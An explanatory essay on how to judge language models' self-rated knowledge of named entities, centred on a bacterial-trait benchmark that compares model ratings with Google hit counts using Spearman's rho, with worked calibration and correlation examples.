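# Choosing a Valid Reference for What a Language Model Ought to Know

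## What does it mean for a language model to be confident about an entity?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, and people can then ask it questions in ordinary language. Many of those questions are about an entity, meaning a particular named thing such as a species, person, town or company. People can also ask the model how much it knows about the entity. The answer may be a percentage or a self-rated knowledge level such as Limited, Moderate or Extensive.

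If such ratings were reliable, a microbiologist filling a database could accept a model's output for the species it rates Extensive and check the others by hand. But to find out whether they are reliable, the microbiologist needs something to compare them with, and it is not obvious what that should be for a rating of a whole entity.

### How a model picks up facts

During training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each point in a passage. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model picks up facts through these adjustments rather than from someone entering them one by one. If many documents continue "*Escherichia coli* is Gram-" with "negative", training gradually makes that continuation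 likely.

Models learn facts gradually and can lose what they have learned. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability that the model gave them. Each encounter raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, from early in training onwards. However, frequency does not fully determine what a model learns. In the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

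A language model has no list of the documents it was trained on. When someone asks it to rate how much it knows about a species, it generates the rating like any other text, and can draw only on the traces that training left in its parameters.

### Three ways to read confidence

The most direct reading of confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. A model produces an answer one token at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore give $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, which here gives $\sqrt[3]{0.36} \approx 0.71$. Confidence is easier to compute with a fixed list of candidate answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska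 and Akbik, 2026) scored sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", then rescaled the scores to sum to one. One weakness of token probabilities is that they apply to a particular wording rather than the fact it expresses. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues) gives an example in which the model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the correct answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to "dedicated". Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold these probabilities.

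Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers match. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared this with three other methods on 685,000 responses to science and arithmetic questions, from up to 20 models whose parameters anyone can download. Agreement was the only method that matched accuracy well. However, it requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The result may also depend on how one varies the question. Kissling and colleagues used five rephrasings of each statement, on small and mostly older models, and found that the share of matching answers alone was a poor guide. Averaging the token probabilities over the rephrasings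 worked much better.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example by rating its own knowledge level. This works with any model, including those whose probabilities are hidden, but the stated figure may reflect habits of phrasing as much as anything about the answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a task about human lifespans. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Müller and colleagues found no relation between stated confidence and accuracy in the instruction-tuned models they tested, which have extra training in following requests. The largest commercial models do better, as the figures below show. A refusal to answer, or abstention, is also a kind of statement,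 and benchmarks often record it as NA.

The three readings can give different results for the same model, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) asks researchers to specify which one they tested.

### Calibration, with ten answers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

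Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about bacteria, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. Three answers in each group are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the 60% group and overconfident by 30 percentage points on the 90% group.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

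$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten answers this gives $0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15$.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

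At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 2.85, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.285. Lower is better, and stating 50% every time, which conveys no information, would have scored slightly better at 0.25.

A model can do well on ECE and poorly on the Brier score. If it states 60% for all ten answers and six are right, its ECE is zero, although its confidence doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time. ECE also changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

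### How well calibrated are language models?

The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested three text-generating models, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found their answer probabilities badly calibrated. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, photosynthesis, 0.00. *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2022) looked at confidence expressed in words ("Obviously, …") instead of numbers. The chatbot it studied sounded confident on 29% of trivia questions, and only 14% of those answers were correct.

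Models have since improved, but unevenly. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Confidence changed too little with difficulty, a pattern psychologists also find in people. When a model had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, its stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Within twenty years, its stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found ECE values from 0.067 to 0.344. Five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence.

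Newer models still differ widely in calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of financial documents to search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder held only relevant files. The test had 41 questions, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' reports for nine recent model families.

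A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometry and then attempt them. Its mean estimate was 0.617, but it solved 9 of the 87, or 0.103. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The estimates were nearly worthless as probabilities, but they would have helped a mathematician decide which problems to start with.

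### From answers to entities

All of these studies had an answer key or a proof checker that served as one. For example, biologists have studied the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* for more than a century, so if a model states with 95% confidence that *E. coli* is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), any textbook gives the outcome $y_i$. A few hundred such answers are enough to compute an ECE.

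If the model rates its knowledge of *E. coli* as Extensive, no textbook contains an outcome to check that rating against. The rating is also not a probability, so neither formula has the probability or the outcome it needs.

Few people would dispute a rating of Extensive for a model's knowledge of *E. coli*. Knowledge of a species like *Qipengyuania sphaerica* is harder to rate. For their benchmark of bacterial knowledge in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) searched Google for the species and got five results. If a model was trained on all five pages and reproduces their content without error, its knowledge could fairly be rated Limited, because there is so little of it, or Extensive, because hardly anything is missing. A model whose training text never mentioned the species should answer NA. The correct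 rating for a single species can therefore differ from model to model. Münch and colleagues state that no ground truth exists for it, because the appropriate level depends on each model's training data, which developers mostly keep private.

Correct answers also do not directly measure how much a model knows about an entity. *Sphaerica* is Latin for spherical, so a model with no information beyond the name could make a decent guess at the shape of the cells. And a model trained on a vast amount of text about *E. coli* may still fail on a question about one rare strain. Confidence about an entity is a summary over an open-ended set of possible questions, so it depends on the questions one picks.

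Researchers therefore need a reference signal, some external or behavioural quantity against which to judge the rating. The main candidates are:

- The hit count estimate is the number of matching pages that a search engine reports for the entity's name.
- Pretraining exposure is how often the name and its aliases occur in the text on which the model trained.
- Page views record how often people opened the entity's Wikipedia article over a stated period.
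- The publication count is the number of papers in a bibliographic database that mention the entity.
- The citation count is the number of later papers that cite those papers.
- The model's own accuracy is the share of test questions about the entity that it answers correctly.

Whether any of these measures captures what a model ought to know is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

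### Ranking five bacteria by hand

Knowledge levels and hit counts have no common unit, so we cannot subtract one from the other as ECE subtracts accuracy from confidence. We can still compare the order in which they rank the entities, using Spearman's rho. This is a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

Münch and colleagues obtained the hit counts below. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented for the example.

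| Species | Google hits | Rank by hits | Rating | Rank by rating | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 118 million | 1 | 9 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 70 million | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 34 million | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Qipengyuania sphaerica* | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

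With $n$ entities and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Rho does not depend on the size of the gaps. Swapping the last two species, which differ by a single search result, lowers rho exactly as much as swapping the first two, which differ by 48 million. Rho is also insensitive to inflated ratings. Adding a point to each of the lower four ratings leaves the order, and therefore rho, much the same.

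Coarse ratings produce ties. If the model rates the first three species Extensive and the last two Limited, the tied species share the average of their ranks (2, 2, 2, 4.5 and 4.5). The ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks is then 0.87, below 1 even though the model has put no pair in the wrong order.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, applied rho to a signal read from inside the model before it answers. Probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity, separated real entities from invented ones in every model family tested. Whether the probe scores also rose with an entity's popularity depended on the family. The average rho was between 0.28 and 0.57 in two families adapted to Polish, but never exceeded 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka then altered the familiarity signal inside one Gemma model. Shifting it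 in one direction raised the refusal rate for questions about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting it in the other cut the rate for unknown entities from 73% to zero. Familiarity with a name and the tendency to admit ignorance are therefore separate in a model, and a poor self-rating could come from a fault in either.

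## How did a benchmark of bacterial knowledge use Google hit counts?

Microbiologists describe a bacterium by its traits, such as the shape of its cells, whether it can move and whether it causes disease. This information is scattered across papers, handbooks and databases. Specialists copy it into structured tables by hand, which is slow, so the tables have many gaps. Münch and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could fill those gaps given only a species' name.

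A model may produce a plausible trait for a species it has no information about, so Münch and colleagues had models rate their own knowledge and tried using the ratings as a filter. They tested the ratings on invented species names and against known traits, both of which have right answers. They also wanted to know whether the ratings made sense across thousands of real species, but they had no right answers to check those ratings against.

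### Collecting the ratings

The species names came from Bugphyzz, a public dataset of microbial traits. Münch and colleagues used one list of 3,884 species with fairly complete trait records and another of 15,256 species with sparse ones. The real-species test covered only the 3,884, so it left out many of the species that appear in few texts, for which a microbiologist would most need a trustworthy rating.

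The benchmark tested 22 models on the species names, chosen from a panel of 57 for variety and to limit the cost. The panel dates from 2023 to 2025, so the results describe models now at least a generation old. Each model received the same prompt for every species and had to answer NA, Limited, Moderate or Extensive. Software sorted near-synonyms into these levels, for example by counting "minimal" as Limited.

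Münch and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This makes the ratings easier to reproduce, but the test doesn't measure how much a model's rating of a species would vary between attempts.

### Agreement between models

In place of ground truth, Münch and colleagues used two substitutes, which were agreement between the models and Google hit counts.

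They measured agreement with Shannon entropy. It is zero when all models choose the same level and grows as their choices spread out. If $p_i$ is the share of models that choose level $i$, the entropy for a species is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose that 11 of the 22 models rate a species Limited, 7 rate it Moderate and 4 answer NA. The shares are 0.5, 0.318 and 0.182. With logarithms to base 2, this gives

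$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.318 \times 1.652 + 0.182 \times 2.459 \approx 1.47 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum is 2 bits, for models that spread evenly over all four levels.

The models disagreed about nearly every species:

| Different levels chosen for a species | Number of species | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One (all models agree) | 91 | 2.3% |
| Two | 1,046 | 26.9% |
| Three | 2,291 | 59.0% |
| Four | 456 | 11.7% |

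These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a species moves out of the top row if even one model differs from the rest. A split of 21 to 1 has an entropy of only 0.27 bits. Still, 71% of the species received three or four different levels, so the models clearly did not share a scale.

Entropy also ignores the order of the levels. It is 1 bit whether the models split evenly between Limited and Moderate or between NA and Extensive, although the second split is a much more serious disagreement.

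The ratings look sensible for the species on which all models agreed. The models rated *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, as Extensive. They rated *Chryseobacterium ginsengisoli* and *Chryseobacterium endophyticum*, which biologists first described in 2013 and 2017, as Limited. Münch and colleagues think these results validate the rating scheme.

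I would use agreement between models only as a sanity check, because it is a weak substitute for ground truth. If the right rating depends on a model's training data, then models with different training data should sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Models trained on mostly the same web pages could also make the same mistake.

Münch and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to the species' names. Some species, such as *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, have recently moved to another genus. Other names differ by a letter or two (*terra* and *terrae*), combine several Latin words (*albiflaviniger*) or contain a prefix such as "pseudo-" that suggests a different organism. Names can also distort a hit count, because a search for *Metamycoplasma arthritidis* misses pages that use only the older name, *Mycoplasma arthritidis*.

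### The web alignment score

For their other substitute, Münch and colleagues searched Google for the exact two-part name of each species and recorded the number of results. They then computed a web alignment score for each model as follows:

1. They coded Limited as 1, Moderate as 2 and Extensive as 3.
2. They dropped every species for which the model had answered NA.
3. They ranked the remaining species by code and by hit count, averaging the ranks of ties.
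4. They computed Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

The paper also mentions taking the logarithm of the hit counts, which doesn't change rho because it keeps the species in the same order.

Dropping the NA answers matters more. Every species in the test is real, so an NA answer indicates that the model does not recognise the name or has nothing to go on. That is arguably the most useful answer a model can give about an obscure species, but the score does not directly reward it. The score also does not directly penalise a model that answers NA for *E. coli*.

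The hit counts ran from 118 million for *E. coli* down to 4 for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. OpenAI's gpt-4 had a rho of 0.704, and its smaller model gpt-4o-mini had 0.362. Münch and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how freely the models used the top level, Extensive. gpt-4 gave that rating to 111 species, or 3% of the list, while gpt-4o-mini gave it to 1,391, or 36%, so many famous and obscure species tied for the top rank.

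Münch and colleagues suggest that smaller models may overestimate their familiarity with a species, or may apply a lower threshold for the word "Extensive". We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. They also report that gpt-4 and gpt-5-nano answered NA about twice as often as other models, and think this caution partly explains their high scores. NA answers are left out of the calculation, so they can only have helped indirectly, presumably because these models avoided rating some species that they would otherwise have put in the wrong order.

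Larger and newer models generally scored higher, while gemma-3-27B and some earlier Claude models scored lowest. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a web page about the project, Münch and colleagues describe models with a strong correlation as better calibrated. They use the word more loosely than usual, because the score involves no right answers. A diagram on the same site, *Web Alignment Flow*, classifies a rating of Extensive for a species with little web presence as poor alignment. This assumes that a model should not know a lot about a species with few web pages.

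### Hit counts and missing trait records

Münch and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that hit counts reflect how well biologists have documented a species. Among the 3,884 species, those with fewer Google results have more gaps in their trait records. The trait records come from specialists rather than a search engine, so the two sources give each other some support.

However, hit counts are only loosely linked to how complete a species' records are. *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* and *Qipengyuania sphaerica* have only 4 and 5 hits, yet both are on the list of species with fairly complete records. A single paper introducing a new species can fill several columns of a table by reporting its cell shape, Gram stain and motility. The comparison also did not involve a language model. It supports hit counts as a rough measure of documentation, but a well-documented species may still be rare in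 a particular model's training text.

The researchers also describe the numbers inconsistently. The paper calls them Google search results, but their companion web page, *Evaluating LLM performance on fundamental microbial phenotype prediction*, labels them "Google Scholar search counts", which would mean academic documents. That label is probably a slip, since 118 million is far too many academic documents for one species. Elsewhere the page discusses the numbers as "search demand", meaning how often people look a species up. Web pages, academic documents and searches are different quantities, and a species in the news could have many searches but few papers.

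### The wording of the prompt

The benchmark compares the hit counts with a rating whose meaning depends on the prompt. The website of MicrobeLLM, the software that runs the benchmark, gives the full wording of three general prompts, called Templates 1, 2 and 3.

Template 1 defines the levels by how much information is "available" and has no NA option. Template 2 adds NA and describes the levels at greater length, in terms of the scientific literature. Template 3, which Münch and colleagues used for the real-species test, instructs the model to judge a species "based on the extent of available data and research". It then gives criteria and examples:

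| | Limited | Moderate | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strains | Fewer than 5 | 5–10 | More than 10 |
| Subspecies | Fewer than 2 | 2–4 | More than 4 |
| Scientific articles | Fewer than 10 | 10–50 | More than 50 |
| Genome sequences | No complete one | Partial, or one complete | Several complete |
| Presence in culture collections (stores of living samples) | Absent or very few strains | Moderate | Widespread |
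| Examples in the prompt | *Chryseobacterium solincola*, *Bacillus eiseniae* | *Lactobacillus plantarum*, *Pseudomonas putida* | *Escherichia coli*, *Bacillus subtilis*, *Streptococcus pneumoniae* |

These criteria all concern how much biologists have studied the species, so a model that follows the instructions will estimate the size of a literature rather than the extent of its own knowledge. On the project's web page, Münch and colleagues instead define the levels by what the model knows, with Limited meaning "I know only basic facts or context" and NA meaning "I don't know". The models in the test never saw that wording.

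The two readings often give the same answer, because a model's estimate of how much biologists have written about a species comes from the same training as its knowledge of the species. But they can differ. A small model might learn from thousands of passing mentions that a bacterium is important, yet retain few facts about it. It could then correctly rate the literature Extensive and fail most questions about the species. Conversely, a model that can reproduce everything ever written about *Q. sphaerica* should still answer Limited under Template 3, because there are so few articles.

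Outsiders cannot inspect most models' training text, but anyone can count articles, genome sequences and strains. An approximate answer key is therefore possible for the question Template 3 actually poses. One could count how many of the 3,884 species have more than 50 articles and see whether the total is closer to gpt-4's 111 or gpt-4o-mini's 1,391. Despite its higher web alignment score, gpt-4 might have put too few species in the top level.

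The correlation with Google hits also becomes less surprising. A model that follows Template 3 estimates how much scientists have written about a species, and a hit count estimates how much everyone has written about it. The two should agree fairly well even if the model has no insight into its own knowledge.

The template's criteria can conflict. A species with 60 articles, one complete genome sequence and no named subspecies meets one criterion for each of the three levels, and the template has no rule for choosing among them. The template also gives *Pseudomonas putida* as an example of Moderate, although biologists have published far more than 50 articles about it.

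The examples also weaken the evidence from agreement between models. All 22 models rated *E. coli* Extensive, but that answer was in the prompt. The models also agreed that *C. ginsengisoli* and *C. endophyticum* were Limited, but both belong to the same genus as the prompt's example of a Limited species. The models may have reached these ratings without help, as they must have for *K. pneumoniae*, which is not in the prompt. But a cleaner test would exclude the example species, and perhaps their close relatives, from the count.

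A model's rating of its own knowledge depends partly on the prompt, and small changes in wording can have large effects. When Münch and colleagues tested llama-3-8b-instruct, a small model from Meta, on invented species names, its ratings indicated some knowledge of 97.5% of them under Template 2 and 74% under Template 3, although both templates allow NA as an answer.

In response to reviewers, Münch and colleagues later added 13 prompts, one per trait, to check whether a model's rating of a whole species matches its ratings for individual traits. These prompts begin "Determine your level of scientific knowledge", which does refer to the model. They also tell it to answer NA if it cannot separate what it knows about the species from a general assumption about related bacteria. But the definition of Extensive refers to "comprehensive species-specific literature", so the model still has to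 judge both its own knowledge and the published record in a single rating. A simple way to separate the two judgements would be to ask for each in its own prompt, for the same species, and compare the answers.

### Hit counts for eight sports leagues

Münch and colleagues used hit counts to judge self-ratings. An aerospace engineer who posts as Jadair used them to predict accuracy, so their usefulness can be tested. In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Jadair treated the number of Google results as a rough guide to how much a model's training data contained about a topic.

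The topics were eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League (NFL) down to the Finnish Women's Basketball League. For each one, Jadair searched for the league's name followed by "2023" and noted the number of results. Jadair then asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the league's total playing time in hours in the season ending in 2023, including play-offs but not overtime. The model answered five times per league in each of two runs, and Jadair scored each answer by its relative error:

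$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{answer} - \text{true value}|}{\text{true value}}$$

Gemini was highly accurate for leagues with more than about 50 million results. Below that, its accuracy fell quickly, and it was lowest for the three leagues with the fewest results. Gemini's stated confidence was much less useful. In one case it gave 90% confidence for an answer that was almost 30% wrong.

Eight leagues are too few to establish a threshold, and Jadair notes that it may vary with the topic and the model. A threshold of 50 million hits would be too high for bacteria. Only *E. coli* and *S. aureus* exceed it among the 3,884 species in the benchmark, and models surely know more than a little about some of the others.

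The model could also search the web while answering, so low accuracy for an obscure league may mean either that the training data contained little about it or that the model could not find the right pages. In Jadair's follow-up question, four models had to give the winning score of each league's final game in five different years, with web search turned off. They sometimes declined to answer about seasons within their training period, and 80% of those refusals concerned the three leagues with the fewest Google results. This is more direct evidence that hit counts have some relation to what models learned in training.

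A high hit count did not prevent mistakes. The NFL had the most results of any league, but ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each once gave the length of the games including breaks instead of the playing time. ChatGPT-5-mini also failed to give the score of the 2023 final, even when Jadair repeated the question several times.

The original procedure began with checking the hit count. Jadair later removed this step after readers pointed out that it added little to asking the model an easy question with search turned off.

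## What does a correlation with hit counts show?

The web alignment score of gpt-4 (0.704) is almost twice that of gpt-4o-mini (0.362), but this gap alone does not show that gpt-4 has a much better idea of what it knows. The score is a Spearman's rho, and its size also depends on how many species a model puts at each level, which species it declines to rate, and how much random error the ratings and hit counts contain.

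### Order without calibration

Rho depends only on the order of the hit counts, so taking logarithms doesn't change it, and neither would an error that made Google report ten times too many pages for every species. This is convenient because nobody has to decide how many hits a species needs before a model should rate it Moderate.

The same holds for the ratings. Suppose one model rates 2,900 species Limited and the other 984 Moderate, while a second model rates those same groups Moderate and Extensive. The second model gives every species a higher rating, but both models have the same rho. If the first model's ratings are right, rho can't show that the second model is overconfident about all 3,884 species.

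Rho therefore measures how closely a model's ranking of species matches their ranking by Google hit counts. Calibration requires the ratings to be at the right level. If a calibrated weather forecaster halves every probability of rain, the days stay in the same order but the forecasts are no longer calibrated. A model can have a high web alignment score whether its ratings are all too high, all too low or about right.

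### The ceiling from a few rating levels

Even a model that makes no ordering mistakes cannot reach a rho of 1 on a three-level scale. The hit counts separate thousands of species that the ratings leave tied. The highest possible rho depends on the share of species at each level, and one can derive it in four steps:

1. Line up the species by hit count and rescale their ranks to run from 0 to 1. With many species and no ties, the ranks are spread evenly, and their variance is 1/12.
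2. If the model makes no ordering mistakes, the species at level $k$ occupy an unbroken stretch of this line. A level with a share $p_k$ of the species has a stretch of length $p_k$, and the ranks within it have a variance of $p_k^2/12$.
3. Tied species share their average rank, which is the midpoint of the stretch. The ratings therefore lose all the variance within stretches. Weighted by the size of each level, this comes to $\sum p_k \times p_k^2/12 = \sum p_k^3/12$. The variance of the midpoints is what remains, $(1-\sum p_k^3)/12$.
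4. The hit ranks in each stretch average out to its midpoint, so the covariance between hit ranks and midpoints equals the variance of the midpoints. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{(1-\sum p_k^3)/12}{\sqrt{(1-\sum p_k^3)/12}\;\sqrt{1/12}} = \sqrt{1-\sum_k p_k^3}$$

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, give the variance formula in step 3 for any variable with ties. They call the version of rho that uses average ranks "grade correlation" and keep the name "Spearman's rho" for a version that doesn't adjust for ties. The unadjusted version has a lower ceiling still, at $1-\sum p_k^3$.

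The ceiling varies a lot with how a model distributes its ratings:

| Limited | Moderate | Extensive | $\sum p_k^3$ | Highest possible rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.111 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.514 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.730 | 0.52 |

The formula assumes a long list. For the five bacteria ranked by hand earlier, with three rated Extensive and two Limited, it gives 0.85, while the exact value is 0.87. It also assumes that no two species have the same hit count. Some obscure species probably do, but in a list of 3,884, even a hundred species tied on one count would reduce the variance of the hit ranks by only about 0.002%.

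Adding levels raises the ceiling, but only slightly if the species are already spread evenly. The ceiling is 0.87 for two levels of equal size, 0.94 for three and 0.995 for ten. Simulations in *smartcor* (2026), which describes software for choosing a correlation measure, show a similar loss when the ordering is imperfect. With a true correlation of 0.8, Spearman's rho came out about 0.11 too low on a three-level scale and 0.03 too low on a nine-level scale. Polyserial correlation, which estimates the correlation with the continuous quantity behind the levels, recovered the true value, but it assumes that this quantity is normally distributed.

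The ceiling can reward inflated ratings in a benchmark of bacteria, because biologists have written little about most species. Suppose the right ratings for some list are 90% Limited, 9% Moderate and 1% Extensive. A model that gives exactly these ratings scores at most 0.52. A model that inflates its ratings until each level holds a third of the species would score 0.94 if it kept them in perfect order. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) makes the general point that rho can mislead unless one also knows its possible range.

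Pohle and colleagues recommend Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which doesn't have this ceiling. Among all pairs of species that differ in both rating and hit count, gamma is the share that ratings and hit counts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Gamma is 1 whenever the model makes no ordering mistakes, however the model distributes its ratings.

But gamma can overrate a model that makes few distinctions. A model that rates *E. coli* Extensive and the other 3,883 species Limited has a gamma of 1 and a rho of about 0.03, although its ratings are almost useless. A benchmark could report rho with its ceiling, so that readers can see how many distinctions a model makes and how many of them match the hit counts.

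### Did gpt-4o-mini use "Extensive" too often?

Münch and colleagues think gpt-4o-mini scored low largely because it rated so many species Extensive. The ceiling allows a check on this explanation.

With 36% of the species at that level, the ceiling is lowest if all the others are at a single level:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - 0.358^3 - 0.642^3} \approx 0.83$$

If the others are split evenly between Limited and Moderate, the ceiling is 0.94. The actual score of 0.362 is less than half of either figure, so the model's frequent use of Extensive cannot by itself explain the score. The model must also have ranked many species differently from Google, rating some Extensive while giving lower ratings to others with more hits.

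NA answers leave fewer species in the correlation and so raise the share rated Extensive. The floor of 0.83 holds as long as gpt-4o-mini answered NA for fewer than about 1,700 species. The ceiling would fall to 0.362 only if the model answered NA for about 2,400 species and rated nearly all the rest Extensive. That is unlikely, since Münch and colleagues identify gpt-4 and gpt-5-nano as the models with unusually many NA answers.

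Rarely using the top level doesn't raise a model's ceiling either. gpt-4 rated only 111 species Extensive, so its scale had little more than two levels. Its ceiling was at most about 0.89, even if it answered NA for half the list, and gpt-4o-mini's may well have been higher.

The explanation works better if it refers to which species gpt-4o-mini rated Extensive rather than how many. If the extra species were obscure ones that the model rated above better-known ones, the score would be much lower. Münch and colleagues also suggest that the model has a low threshold for the word "Extensive", but that is a different fault. A model that ranked species by Google hits but had a low threshold would extend the rating to the species with the next most hits, and its score would stay near the ceiling.

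A simplified case gives a sense of the amount of disorder. If all the species below Extensive were at one level, a rho of 0.362 would mean that a randomly chosen Extensive species has more hits than a randomly chosen other species about 72% of the time. A random order would give 50%, and a perfect order 100%. Gamma would be 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

The list is long enough to leave little doubt that gpt-4o-mini's ratings contain some information about hit counts. The results of Pohle and colleagues imply that if ratings and hit counts were unrelated, the standard error of rho would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for 3,884 species. Even a rho of 0.05 would then be three standard errors from zero. This calculation treats the species as independent, which overstates the precision if models tend to give a whole genus the same rating. Even with that caveat, a very weak correlation can be statistically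 significant on a list this long.

### Leaving out the NA answers

The web alignment score excludes species for which a model answered NA. These species are presumably mostly obscure, so the calculation leaves out some of those with low hit counts. Excluding them can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how the model would have rated them.

Suppose three models rate ten species, numbered from the fewest hits to the most. They agree on species 4 to 10 and differ only on the three most obscure. (L, M and E stand for Limited, Moderate and Extensive.)

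| Model | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | L | M | L | M | E | M | E | 0.84 |
| B | M | L | M | L | M | E | M | E | 0.44 |
| C | NA | L | M | L | M | E | M | E | 0.76 |

If model A's ratings for the first three species changed to NA, they would all be the same as model C's, and its score would fall from 0.84 to 0.76. Its Limited ratings for those species were correctly placed and accounted for a good part of its agreement with the hit counts. The same change would raise model B's score from 0.44 to 0.76, because three misplaced ratings would drop out.

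If none of the models has any information about the first three species, model C gives the best answers, but it scores lower than model A. Counting NA as a fourth level below Limited would raise model C's rho to 0.91, the highest of the three. Münch and colleagues could do this with their data because they recorded failed requests and unreadable replies separately from NA answers.

Psychologists call the usual form of this problem restriction of range. If a university admits only applicants with high test scores, the scores will often hardly predict grades among its students, although they might have predicted grades well among all applicants. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) gives an example from audio engineering, comparing a program's estimates of speech quality with listeners' ratings. The correlations were much lower within groups of recordings that listeners had rated similarly than across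 the whole set.

Selection can also raise a correlation. *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection* (McGuire, 1986) uses a small dataset to show that this happens when the selected group has a wider spread of scores than the whole. Model B is a similar case. Six of its ten ratings are Moderate. Without the first three species, only three of seven are, so the standard deviation of the ratings (coded 1 to 3) rises from 0.63 to 0.76.

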